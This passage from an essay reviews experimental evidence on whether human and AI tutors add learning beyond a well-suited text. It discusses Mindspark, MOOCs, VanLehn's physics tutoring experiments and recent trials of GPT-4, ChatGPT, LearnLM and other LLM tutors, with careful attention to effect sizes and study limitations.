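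These children had asked to join, and they got the program on top of ordinary school. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) removed both advantages by testing Mindspark during the school day in 40 public schools in Rajasthan, with 40 more for comparison. The average eighth-grader there was working at a fourth-grade level in mathematics. Computer sessions replaced a quarter to a half of the normal lessons in each subject. After 18 months, Mindspark pupils were ahead by 0.22 SD in mathematics and 0.20 SD in Hindi. They did no better on school exams, probably because those exams were set at grade level and most pupils were still far below it.

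Matching may not explain the whole difference between the Mindspark and Peru results, because Mindspark pupils also had timetabled practice, feedback on wrong answers and an assistant in the computer room. In the third year, when three or four schools had to share an assistant, pupils spent less time on the program and gained less, although the relationship between time spent and progress stayed about the same. That comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that someone has to make sure pupils use even well-matched material.

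De Barros and Ganimian (2023), in *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction*, isolated the effect of matching exercises to each pupil's level. All 1,528 pupils in their trial used the Mindspark software. Half got exercises at their own level, and the other half got only exercises for their school grade. After nine months, the average difference between the groups was 0.05 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.13. But among pupils who had started in the bottom quarter, those given matched exercises scored 0.22 SD higher.

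This is roughly the reverse of the Kenyan pattern. In Kenya, material written for the official grade mostly helped pupils who were already strong, while here adjusting the level mostly helped those who were weak. But the result for the bottom quarter is only marginally significant once de Barros and Ganimian allow for the number of comparisons they made, and 29% of the pupils missed the final test. The schools also had entrance exams, so their pupils probably differed less in ability than pupils elsewhere, which would make adjusting the level look less useful on average. Still, for most of these pupils it added little to a program that already gave them practice and feedback. This fits VanLehn's view that practice and feedback explain much of what tutors achieve.

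### Free online courses

Adults also leave free material unused. Massive open online courses (MOOCs) are university courses that anyone with an internet connection can join. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examined the MOOCs that Harvard and MIT had offered since 2012 and found that fewer than one in ten people who enrolled finished. Times Higher Education's *Online university courses for the masses fail to materialise* reports that the completion rate had not improved in six years and that most learners never came back after their first year.

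Many people who enrol in these courses only want to look around, though critics often treat the completion rate as a failure rate. In an earlier survey of nearly 80,000 people on nine Harvard courses, Justin Reich found that about 20% of those who intended to finish did so, compared with about 5% of those who did not intend to. Intentions clearly matter, but most people who meant to finish did not.

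Low motivation and low comprehension would both produce this result, and the difference matters for the tutoring reply. A better explanation may help someone who is confused, but does little for someone who has lost interest. Researchers tried to help learners persist by, for example, asking them to plan their study time. Harvard Gazette's *In intervention study, MOOCs don't make the grade* (2020) reports that these prompts, tested on about 250,000 people, were no "magic bullet". That doesn't mean the remaining problem is comprehension, because a planning survey is a weak remedy for a demanding job or fading interest, and completion rates don't measure whether the people who left had understood the lessons.

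The two causes also reinforce each other, since people who can't follow a course tend to lose interest in it. The Kenyan trial gives better evidence about comprehension, because the researchers knew how well pupils had been doing and asked some of them to read the books. But the stronger pupils may also have been more interested.

### A determined adult with a search engine

A fair objection is that most of this evidence comes from children who had little choice in what they studied. A Kenyan nine-year-old whose book was too hard could not exchange it for an easier one. A determined adult can search for a simpler article, watch a video, look up unfamiliar words and come back to the original later. On this view, the trials show the effect of giving people unsuitable material, while a determined adult can find suitable material on the internet.

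Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students barred from using AI had Google, Wikipedia, a library website and an introductory text of about 1,300 words. They answered 30.6% of the questions correctly on a short test beforehand and 56.3% of a different set afterwards, a rise of 1.02 SD. A week later, they still answered 50.0% correctly on a longer test.

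The 1.02 SD is not comparable with the 0.02 SD from Kenya, because it compares students' scores on a narrow test before and after they were given the material, while the Kenyan figure compares two groups who were both at school. Still, it is hard to believe the students would have improved this much without the material. For capable readers and an introductory topic, the gap between having information and being able to use it can evidently be small.

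But these students attended a selective American college and had an average SAT score of 1386, so they were more like the strongest fifth in Kenya than the rest. They also started with a suitable text that Contractor and Reyes had prepared for them. Someone working alone has to find one, and has to know what they have failed to understand before they can search for help with it. Some subjects may have no such text, only popular articles that are too shallow and research papers that are too hard.

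A critic who makes this objection also gives up the strong form of the repackaging claim. An easier text is the result of integration, so relying on one means accepting that integration helps. The critic is then arguing that people have already put enough of it online. That may well be true of introductory gene editing, but this doesn't make it true of specialist virology.

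## Whether a tutor adds to a text with the same content

A reader with an easy enough text may need nothing more from a tutor. Only comparing a tutor with a text that has the same content can show whether this is true, and that is hard to do because human tutors don't keep to a script. A tutor who mentions something the text leaves out gives the student extra information as well as extra help.

VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007), in *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?*, took unusual care to deal with this problem in seven experiments on physics teaching. They set out in 1999 to compare two computer tutors, and added human tutors and a reading group as controls. They assumed that students would learn most from the human tutors, less from the programs, and least from the text.

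Earlier research gave mixed support for that assumption. According to their review, tutoring usually beat reading or listening alone, but it usually did no better when the control group also answered questions or solved problems. Evens and Michael, who taught students to predict how medical events affect the heart and circulation, got both results. Students with expert tutors did better than students who only read a text the tutors had written. But when all the students practised making predictions, those who read a printed explanation after a mistake did as well as those who discussed the mistake with a computer.

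### Seven experiments on physics

In most of the experiments, a student first read a question such as this: if a light car and a heavy truck collide head-on, which is hit with greater force, and which changes its motion more? (The forces are equal, but the car's motion changes more because it has less mass.) The student typed a short explanation, then either discussed it with a tutor or read a text about it, and finally saw a model answer. Only the middle step differed between students, so any difference in learning should come from that step.

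The two computer tutors, Why2-Atlas and Why2-AutoTutor, held typed conversations with students but were far more limited than an LLM. Atlas led the student through a chain of short questions and asked extra ones when an answer was wrong. AutoTutor gave hints until the student had produced each point of a good explanation. Both programs worked from the same list, averaging 4.6 correct points and 4.8 likely misconceptions for each physics question.

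The researchers wrote the text by turning Atlas's dialogues into statements. For example, the question of which way gravity acts on a pumpkin became the statement that it acts downwards. Readers got a short lesson on every likely mistake, whether they had made it or not. The human tutors were harder to control, so the researchers used a statistical measure of similarity to compare the tutors' wording with the programs'. In the first experiment, the tutors' wording was about as similar to the programs' as the two programs' wording was to each other's.

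The table gives average scores on the multiple-choice tests, adjusted for what students knew at the start. The tests differed, so scores are comparable only within a row. "Physics students" had taken or were taking college physics, and "novices" had not.

| Students | Material | Average scores | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 physics students | Written for physics students | Human tutor 77%, Atlas 78%, AutoTutor 76%, text 79% | No |
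| 62 physics students | Shorter version of the same | AutoTutor 72%, text 66% | No |
| 67 physics students | AutoTutor or passages from an ordinary textbook | AutoTutor 73%, textbook 61%, no teaching 61% | Yes, for AutoTutor |
| 54 novices | Written for physics students | Spoken human tutor 74%, typed human tutor 66%, text 57% | Yes |
| 84 novices | Shorter version of the same | Human tutor 66%, Atlas 67%, AutoTutor 63%, text 60% | Only among weaker students |
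| 167 novices (two experiments) | Rewritten for novices | Atlas 50%, AutoTutor 47%, text with essays 49%, text only 53% | No |

When the text suited the reader, tutoring had no reliable advantage on these tests. In the experiment with 86 physics students, reading also took less time. Readers worked for about an hour, compared with two hours for students with a human tutor and nearly three for students with a computer tutor. Students with human tutors spent a further two and a half hours waiting for the tutor to type.

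VanLehn and colleagues calculated that this experiment had at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as 1 SD. With about 20 students in each group, it would probably have missed an effect of 0.3 SD. In the experiment with 62 students, which included a second test a week later, the AutoTutor group was ahead on 14 of 17 measures, although no single difference was reliable. The experiments are strong evidence against a large benefit from tutoring when the text is suitable, but they do not rule out a small one.

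The best evidence that reading can be enough comes from the 167 novices. One group read the rewritten text without answering any questions and did as well as the students who had a computer tutor. These two experiments did not include a human tutor because the researchers expected human tutors to teach the prerequisites to students who had not mastered them, and the content would then have differed between groups.

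### When the text is too hard

Tutoring showed its clearest advantage in a study of 54 novices who worked with material written for physics students. They first spent about half an hour on a ten-page summary of the principles, which they could not look at again. On the final test, students who had talked to a human tutor scored 1.64 SD higher than those who had read the text instead, and students who had typed to the same tutor scored 0.80 SD higher.

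These figures come from small groups and a single tutor, a retired physics professor with about 170 hours of practice on this material. The tutored students worked roughly two to two and a half times as long as the readers. The extra time can't fully explain their advantage, because students who typed to the tutor worked longest but learned less than those who spoke with him. Eight of the 42 students who started with a tutor dropped out, and none of the 20 readers did, although the dropouts had the same average starting score as the tutored students who stayed. On the essay test, the typed-tutoring group scored higher than the readers, but the difference was not reliable.

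A follow-up with 84 novices and a shorter version of the material gave weaker support, with no reliable difference overall. Among students who scored below the median at the start, those with a human tutor were 0.69 SD ahead of the readers, but that comparison included only 20 people. Even in this group, neither computer tutor was reliably better than the text, so the finding that dialogue helps with a hard text applies to human tutors.

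VanLehn and colleagues explain the results with the zone of proximal development, a term from developmental psychology for the range of material that a person can manage with help but not alone. In their account, a tutor makes a large difference when a text is within that range, but the reader can manage without one when the text is below it. The explanation fits all of the experiments, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and they judged where each text fell relative to the range rather than measuring its difficulty separately.

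They also point out that the human tutors may have added content. The harder text was written on the assumption that readers could analyse horizontal and vertical motion separately, as anyone can after a semester of college physics. A tutor could explain this to a novice who was lost, but the text could not. So the tutoring and the text probably differed most in content in the experiment where the tutors did better. That makes the experiment a poor test of whether conversation itself teaches, but it weakens the tutoring reply much less. Every introductory physics textbook covers separating horizontal from vertical motion, so a tutor who notices that a student needs it and supplies it at the right moment is integrating public information.

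### Research papers and beginners' guides

Scientists write papers for other specialists, so they leave out what any colleague would know. A newcomer reading such a paper is much like the novices who read the physics students' text, and probably worse off, since a research field takes far longer to learn than a semester of mechanics. If the physics results carry over, explanation should help most with research papers, the kind of source critics mean when they say the information is already published.

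However, nobody in these experiments read a research paper, and a text can be so hard that a tutor is not enough. The researchers noticed in the transcripts that novices struggled badly with the physics students' material even with a tutor's help. Tutoring that raises someone's score on a basic mechanics test from 57% to 74% might do little for a person who lacks several years of training.

A well-written beginner's guide would reduce the tutor's advantage, perhaps to almost nothing. But the text that matched the tutors in the physics experiments was unusually well prepared. The researchers developed the questions and model answers behind it by studying written answers from 120 students and four experts, and transcripts of the physics professor tutoring students online. The text made each point several times in different words and directly addressed the mistakes students were likely to make.

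Physics students spent about 80 minutes reading passages from a popular conceptual physics textbook, chosen to cover the same principles. They scored no higher than students who had received no teaching, and 1.02 SD lower than AutoTutor's students. The readers wrote no essays, spent less time on the material than the AutoTutor group, and had already studied similar books in their courses. The passages also introduced principles more than they applied them, but the test required students to apply them. Any of these differences could explain the result. In similar research on computer literacy, AutoTutor's lead over a textbook shrank when the researchers removed material from the book that the program did not teach.

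A critic therefore can't assume that any introductory textbook is suitable. An LLM can serve as a guide as well as a tutor, because a user can ask it to rewrite a difficult passage for a beginner. If the rewrite is accurate, the user gets the suitable text that was missing and may benefit from it without being tutored in the usual sense.

### Tutors who stop explaining

Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001), in *Learning from human tutoring*, tested whether tutors help by explaining, as people who compare chatbots with tutors usually assume. Eleven nursing and biology students with no tutoring experience each taught one eighth-grader about the circulatory system. Each pair went through 86 sentences from a school biology textbook, one at a time, and the tutor could teach in any way. A week later, each tutor taught a different pupil, but had to avoid explanations and feedback and instead encourage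 the pupil to talk, for example by asking what a sentence meant.

The tutors largely did as they were told. The average number of explanatory statements in a session fell from 327 to 7, while the length of the sessions stayed the same at about 1.8 hours. The pupils' scores hardly changed:

| Type of question | Tutors explained freely | Tutors mostly asked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stated in the text | 64% | 65% |
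| Answer requires combining sentences | 45% | 46% |
| Harder inference | 35% | 33% |
| Applying the ideas to health | 31% | 41% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though with 11 pupils in each group, only a very large one would have been. The tutors also had a week's more experience by the time they taught the second group. Chi and colleagues did not include pupils who read the passage without a tutor. They refer instead to a 1994 experiment with a nearly identical passage, in which 14 students who had to explain each sentence to themselves scored 0.37 SD higher than 10 students who read the text twice. An experimenter prompted the students who explained, but mostly with general questions that contained no biology.

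About 46% of the tutors' explanatory statements contained information that was not in the passage, such as facts about cholesterol and high blood pressure, so this comparison did not strictly hold content constant either. The explanations helped when tutors gave away the answer to a test question. On those questions, their pupils earned 75% of the available marks, compared with 44% for the pupils whose tutors had only asked questions. Overall scores were about equal, so the pupils who got no explanations must have done better on other questions.

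Among pupils whose tutors mostly asked questions, better readers scored higher on every type of test question, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.86. Among pupils whose tutors explained freely, reading ability had no significant correlation with scores. Eleven pupils are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the physics results. An explanation adds little for someone who can already follow the text, but someone who can't may depend on it.

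This complicates the comparison between tutors and chatbots, because a chatbot by default mostly explains, and Chi and colleagues found no measurable loss in learning when tutors stopped explaining. Their result suggests that explanation matters less than people think for a capable reader with a suitable text, but it provides little evidence about an adult trying to understand a paper written for specialists.

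### The interaction plateau

VanLehn (2011), in the slides *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, rejects the expectation that more conversation produces more learning, which would follow if conversation were what made tutoring work. In VanLehn's review, step-by-step intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) did about as well as human tutors. Programs that commented only on the final answer had a much smaller effect, 0.31 SD, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*.

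VanLehn calls this pattern the interaction plateau. Students gain a lot when something checks each step of their work, but little more when they can also talk about it. *Interaction plateau*, a page on the evidence by LearnLab, a US learning research centre, describes a study by Reif and Scott of 45 students on one physics course. One group of 15 did their homework in a room with two human tutors, another used a program that checked each step, and the rest did their homework as usual. Compared with the usual homework, the human tutors had an effect of 1.31 SD and the program 1.01 SD, a difference that was not reliable. LearnLab notes that the tutors and the program both taught a problem-solving method that the other students might never have seen, so part of their advantage may have come from extra content.

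The plateau claim applies to tasks with several clear steps and assumes that all students learn the same content. LearnLab also accepts the exception from the physics experiments, that a human tutor can help "translate" a text that is too far above the students' level.

What the evidence shows depends partly on how researchers classify each kind of teaching. In the physics experiments, most readers wrote an answer, read a lesson about possible mistakes and then corrected their answers. VanLehn and colleagues treat this as reading with minimal interaction, so the fact that these readers did as well as the tutored students counts against a benefit from tutoring. LearnLab classifies the same activity as a simple form of step-by-step tutoring, so the result supports the plateau. But the novices who only read the rewritten text did just as well, although the plateau predicts that they should have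 learned less.

For the repackaging claim, the plateau suggests that a chatbot doesn't need to be exceptionally good at conversation to match a human tutor, and that a workbook with full solutions could provide part of the benefit, since readers can check their own steps against it. But a workbook can't show readers where they made an unexpected mistake.

*Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 107 comparisons involving more than 14,000 learners. Students who used a computer tutor scored 0.35 SD higher than students who used textbooks or workbooks, and 0.42 SD higher than students in large classes with a teacher. Scores did not differ significantly between students who used a computer tutor and students who had an individual human tutor.

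The 0.35 SD is a useful estimate of what a tutor adds to an ordinary book, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tutoring. A program and a textbook on the same subject can differ in what they cover, how closely they match the test and how much practice they require. Given the results of the physics experiments, at least some of the 0.35 SD very likely comes from such differences.

### A GPT-4 tutor beside a textbook

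All of these programs were much less capable than an LLM. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment at the Technical University of Berlin with a tutor based on GPT-4, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2023. Fischer and colleagues analysed results from 334 university students, who studied excerpts from an introductory economics textbook. They chose this book because it is known for being clear to beginners, which left the tutor less room to help by explaining the material more clearly.

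All the students first read five pages and took a test, which measured their starting level. They then had 25 minutes to study another seven pages, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- 112 students had only the text.
- 102 students had the text and the AI tutor for the whole 25 minutes.
- 120 students had only the text for 10 minutes, then the text and the tutor for the last 15.

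The tutor searched the course material for relevant passages when it answered a question. Students could not take notes or open other websites. Afterwards, they answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the text or the tutor, and earned €0.25 for each correct answer. The test therefore measured what they could do unaided, though only over a few minutes.

| Group | Gain over text alone | Approximate 95% interval |
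|---|---|---|
| Either kind of access to the tutor | 0.23 SD | 0.02 to 0.43 |
| Access throughout | 0.34 SD | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| Access after 10 minutes | 0.13 SD | −0.11 to 0.37 |

The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors. A gain of 0.23 SD would move the median student to about the 59th percentile, and in this experiment it meant a score about 6% higher. The gain with delayed access was not statistically significant.

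Fischer and colleagues predicted that students would learn more if they had to read first. The results went in the opposite direction, but the difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), so the experiment gives weak evidence that delaying access is harmful. Students with delayed access also had the tutor for 10 fewer minutes, which may account for the entire difference.

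The "reading effort" in the paper's title is the time students spent reading before they first messaged the tutor. With access throughout, they read for an average of 5.7 minutes. With delayed access, they read for 11.2 minutes, only slightly longer than they had to. Most students evidently did not give the whole task to the chatbot right away. But the measure excludes reading after the first message, so it can't show whether they read less overall. The control group had nothing to do but read for the full 25 minutes.

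The two AI groups also used the tutor differently. Students with access throughout asked few questions at the beginning and more as time went on. Those who had to wait sent many messages as soon as they got access, then fewer and fewer. Fischer and colleagues think that immediate access let students clear up difficulties as they arose, while the others had to save up their questions. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

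The benefit seemed larger for students who had done badly on the first test, as the physics experiments would suggest. It also seemed larger for those who said they rarely procrastinated or didn't mind being bored. The tutor had almost no effect on students who cared more than average about not being bored. Fischer and colleagues call these comparisons suggestive because the groups were small and the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

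The overall result differs from that of the physics experiments, in which tutoring had no reliable advantage over a text that suited the reader, probably because of sample size. With more than 100 students in each group, Fischer and colleagues could detect an effect that the physics experiments would usually have missed. Their control group was also unusually passive, since it could not take notes and had no practice questions. Having to answer questions while reading might have closed some of the gap. The tutor drew on the textbook, but GPT-4 could add examples or background from its training, so the content was similar but not strictly the same.

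Even so, this is a fairly direct test of the claim that an AI adds nothing to a text. The students already had the right pages, written clearly and at the right level, and still learned more with the AI. The experiment is evidence against the strong form of the repackaging claim, but a gain of 0.23 SD on seven pages of economics doesn't rule out the moderate form.

### Where the advantage comes from

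"Explanation" covers several kinds of help, some of which a book can provide more easily than others. The experiments suggest three possible causes of a tutor's advantage and rule out a fourth, saved search time, for their own results.

The most likely reason the human tutors did so well with novices whose text was too hard is that they filled gaps in the novices' background knowledge. A tutor can fill the gaps a particular reader has, including ones that the writer of a glossary or introductory chapter didn't expect. An LLM should be good at this, provided the reader notices the gap and asks.

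Students often learn when they discover that they are wrong. In *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003) analysed about 125 hours of physics tutoring by experts. Students rarely learned from an explanation unless they had first got stuck or made a mistake. Even then, explanations only sometimes helped.

A tutor may not need to diagnose the student's error. In the physics experiments, a text that covered every likely mistake did as well as programs that tried to find each student's own mistakes. Ma and colleagues found that computer tutors had a positive effect whether or not they gave feedback or modelled students' misconceptions. Human tutors can also be poor at diagnosing errors. Chi and colleagues describe a student who showed confusion six times while working on a problem, and the tutor ignored it five times. A good text may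 therefore be enough for common mistakes. An individual response should matter more when the mistake is unusual or the reader is unaware of it.

**Prompting the learner to think.** The pupils whose tutors stopped explaining did well, and so did the students who explained each sentence to themselves. A tutor's questions also make it harder to skim a difficult passage or stop paying attention. But a book can include questions too. VanLehn and colleagues cite an experiment in which students learned more from a recorded lecture with probing questions than from a computer tutor, although the questions may have added content. The novices learned just as much without answering any questions, which is evidence against prompting as the cause, at least when a text is short and clear. Someone who only wants an answer may get less of this benefit from a chatbot than from a demanding textbook.

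**Saving search time** can't explain any of the main results above, because the researchers gave every reading group its text. In Berlin they also blocked the rest of the internet. At most, the AI tutor saved students a little time in finding the right paragraph among seven pages. Outside an experiment, people have to find a suitable text themselves, and an LLM may save them hours of looking. Same-content comparisons leave out that benefit, so they could understate what an AI adds for someone who starts with only a search engine, though not for someone who already has a good guide.

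## AI tutors compared with books, web search and human tutors

If the control group in a trial has to find its own material online, the measured benefit of the AI includes the search time it saves. Several trials of LLM tutors have this design, while others compare an LLM with ordinary lessons, human tutors or no teaching. All of these trials are relevant to the third premise of the tutoring reply, that AI systems can do what tutors do, but only comparisons with books and the internet measure what an AI adds to information people already have.

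### Ordinary sources with and without ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment with 211 students. The control group, American undergraduates, had 35 minutes to study a topic and write an essay using Google, Wikipedia and a short text. About half of the 211 students could use these sources and also had ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Both groups took the tests without any help.

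Students with access to AI got 7.2 percentage points more of the questions right than students without it (0.28 SD). On a longer test a week later, they were still ahead by 3.9 points (0.21 SD). The later result is weaker evidence (p = 0.068), since a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time if access to AI made no difference. About a third of the students with access never used their account, which lowers both figures. Contractor and Reyes estimate that using the AI raised scores by 0.41 SD on the same day and 0.30 SD a week later.

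Students in the AI group were more likely to cheat on the same-day test, and the share who admitted looking things up was about 10 percentage points higher in that group. Excluding students who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD, while excluding only those whom supervisors caught reduces it to 0.24 SD. Either exclusion may bias the comparison, because students who cheat may differ from the rest in other ways. Nobody admitted to cheating on the later test and supervisors caught nobody, so its 0.21 SD gain is arguably the better estimate, despite its weaker p-value.

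Both groups of students worked for about 33 minutes, but the AI group spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra reading these students had time for because they had help with the essay, rather than from ChatGPT's explanations.

A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the students by how they had used ChatGPT. This table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations:

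| How students used ChatGPT | Number of students | Test on the day | Test a week later | Essay on the day | Essay a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For explanations and feedback | 46 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| For both | 20 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| To write the essay | 7 | 0.29 | −0.24 | 1.50 | −0.14 |

The seven students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better essays, but a week later, when they had to write alone, the advantage was gone. Seven students are far too few to show whether they learned less than the control group. The students also chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The pattern is plausible, but this experiment can't establish that asking for explanations caused their better scores.

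Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much they thought AI would help, and the answers suggest that people's impressions of how much an LLM would help them are a poor substitute for a comparison with a control group. Students who had not used AI guessed it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect. Students in the AI group guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the measured effect.

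### Other trials against the internet

Two small medical trials, which Contractor and Reyes summarize, found larger gains. Gan and colleagues had third-year medical students in China spend a week revising orthopaedics with either GPT-4 or ordinary internet resources. Among the 110 students who finished, the GPT-4 group scored 0.40 SD higher on a 214-question exam. Kavadella and colleagues had dental students in Cyprus complete a radiation biology assignment using either ChatGPT or a conventional literature search. Seventy students then took a surprise ten-question test, and the ChatGPT group scored 0.52 SD higher.

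Both estimates are very uncertain because the trials had so few students. Assuming groups of equal size, the 95% intervals run from roughly 0.02 to 0.78 SD for Gan's trial and from 0.04 to 1.0 SD for Kavadella's, so the true benefit in either could be close to zero.

A larger trial found no benefit from adding ChatGPT to web browsing. Franco and colleagues gave 572 students at the University of Nottingham a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto, followed by about 20 minutes of practice questions. During the practice, some students could only browse the web, some could also use ChatGPT freely, and some had ChatGPT with brief written advice on using it to learn. Compared with the browsing group, students with free access scored 0.04 SD higher on the exam and those with the advice scored 0.12 SD lower, but neither difference was statistically reliable.

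One likely reason is that students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions. All the students had just had a suitable lesson, so they needed practice more than explanation, and the chatbot gave those who had it a way to avoid practice. It's also possible that ChatGPT had a small benefit that the trial didn't detect. If the three groups were about the same size, the interval for free access extends to about 0.24 SD, which includes the result measured a week later in Contractor and Reyes's own trial.

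The four comparisons with the internet average about 0.20 SD on the first test after studying, weighted by the number of students. The average drops to about 0.12 if it includes the Esperanto students who got written advice. This is a crude calculation on four quite different trials, but it gives some idea of what ChatGPT adds for students who can already search the web.

### An average from 14 trials

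To put their own result in context, Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies from 2023 to 2026. Each study had to randomly assign at least 50 participants and test them without AI. The participants had to be students, not working professionals or general online volunteers. The control group could not have AI or a special substitute for it, such as a human tutor or structured hints. Each study also had to report an effect in standard deviations and its margin of error, or enough information to calculate them.

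Counting only unassisted learning, the average effect was 0.19 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. That would move the median student to about the 58th percentile.

The 14 control groups did not all have the same thing. Sorting them by what they had gives three rough categories:

| What the control group had | Number of trials | Range of effects |
|---|---|---|
| The same lesson, text or exercises without AI | 7 | −0.19 to 0.86 SD |
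| The internet or a literature search | 3 | −0.12 to 0.52 SD |
| Ordinary teaching | 4 | −0.07 to 0.26 SD |

The trials in the top row come closest to holding content constant, and their results vary the most. They include the Berlin economics experiment and a trial in Turkish schools in which pupils who had practised with plain GPT-4 did worse than those who had practised without it. In a trial by Hou and colleagues, 95 undergraduates revised construction engineering from lecture slides, with or without an AI assistant. Those who followed a structured sequence of prompts scored 0.86 SD higher than the group with slides alone, while those who used the assistant as they liked scored only 0.09 SD higher. This large difference suggests that an average across trials is a poor guide to how much any one person will gain.

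The largest effects (0.40 SD or more) also all come from trials with fewer than 200 students, and no trial with more than 500 found an effect above 0.26 SD. Kraft and colleagues likewise found smaller effects in larger trials of human tutoring. If small trials with disappointing results have gone unpublished here too, the true average is below 0.19 SD.

Still, this evidence would be hard to explain if the true average effect were zero. The two largest trials that found a benefit, in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, are not small, and their estimates are close to the average.

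### Against a taught class

The best-known trial of an AI tutor compares it with a class rather than a text. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a tutor they had built for an introductory physics course at Harvard. In the autumn of 2023, 194 students studied surface tension and fluid flow in consecutive weeks, one topic in class and the other with the AI tutor. The class used active learning, in which students spend much of the time solving problems and discussing them.

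*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reported that students learned more in less time with an AI tutor than in an active-learning class. The class was a strong comparison. Kelly Miller, one of the researchers, described the course as "very, very well taught" in Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), and said its teachers had refined it over many iterations.

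A class has to move at one speed, though, while a student working alone with a tutor can slow down or skip ahead, as they could with a good book. Kestin and colleagues also designed the tutor around their own lessons, so its success reflects their teaching skill as well as the language model. The trial is good evidence that an AI can introduce students to difficult material, which is the use they recommend, but it can't show that the AI did better than a well-written chapter would have.

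### Against human tutors

Two trials compare AI with individual human tutors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British company with an online mathematics platform, report a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When pupils got a question wrong, the platform offered 91 of them a hint written in advance for that mistake. It offered the other 74 a typed conversation with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash trained for teaching. The platform chose between the human tutor and LearnLM at random each time.

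| Help after a mistake | Correct on a second try at the same question | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The hint is a short piece of well-targeted text, so the top row is the closest thing here to a book. Pupils were far more likely to correct their immediate mistake after a conversation than after a hint, but much of that advantage had disappeared by the next topic, where they had to solve a new problem without help. On these new problems, LearnLM's lead was 10 percentage points over the hints and 5.5 points over human tutors. The 95% interval for the lead over human tutors was −1.4 to 12.4, so the trial doesn't show whether LearnLM was better than them or about as good.

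LearnLM also had a lot of help. A qualified teacher read every message before it went out and could change or replace it. The teachers approved about three-quarters of the messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in 3,617. They edited most often for pace, because LearnLM tended to keep asking probing questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. The platform also gave the model the misconception that probably lay behind each wrong answer, so people had done some of the integration before the conversation began.

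*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors without a supervisor and on a much larger scale. In the summer of 2026, 2,383 people took half of a practice GRE, the American exam for admission to graduate school. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching educational videos unrelated to the exam. Afterwards they took a second test with new questions. The AI tutors were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with short instructions.

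People with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos (interval 4.08 to 8.21), or one or two more correct answers out of 27. The difference is about 0.3 standard deviations of first-test scores, a respectable gain for an hour.

Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI and human tutors are equivalent. They chose a difference small enough to ignore, 0.25 SD or about 4.1 points, and checked whether the whole confidence interval fell within that margin. People with AI tutors gained 0.6 points less than people with human tutors, and the 90% interval ran from 2.2 points less to 1.0 more, which is within the margin. An ordinary significance test can't show equivalence, because a small trial can miss a real difference.

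It also passed for the mathematics half of the exam alone, but not for the verbal half, where the human tutors had a higher average gain than any of the AI tutors. This doesn't prove that the human tutors were better, but the trial could not rule out a difference large enough to matter.

The comparison with human tutors rests on much less data than the total number of participants suggests. Only 140 of the 2,469 sessions had a human tutor, and nine tutors taught each half of the exam. Pupils of the same tutor tend to get similar results, and adjusting for this left the researchers with fewer than two effective degrees of freedom, too few for the usual statistical corrections to be reliable. The finding that AI tutors beat unrelated videos is much more secure.

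That benefit may be overstated, because the researchers excluded 186 AI sessions in which the person had barely used the tutor and could not apply the same filter to people watching videos. This may have removed the least motivated people from the AI group only. Northcutt and colleagues also acknowledge that no group worked through practice questions alone. An hour with a book of GRE questions and answers might have produced much of the 6 points, so *StudentBench* provides hardly any evidence about what AI tutors add to a book, though it is evidence that they can do roughly what human tutors do.

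### Field trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

Results from an hour in a laboratory may not hold over months of ordinary school. De Simone and colleagues tested Microsoft Copilot with 759 secondary school students in Nigeria, who used it to practise English in teacher-guided after-school sessions. Contractor and Reyes report that these students scored 0.24 SD higher than the control group on an English test and 0.21 SD higher on the school's own end-of-term exam. The exam result is encouraging because the researchers did not write the exam. But the students using Copilot also received extra time and a teacher's attention, and either could account for part of the gain.

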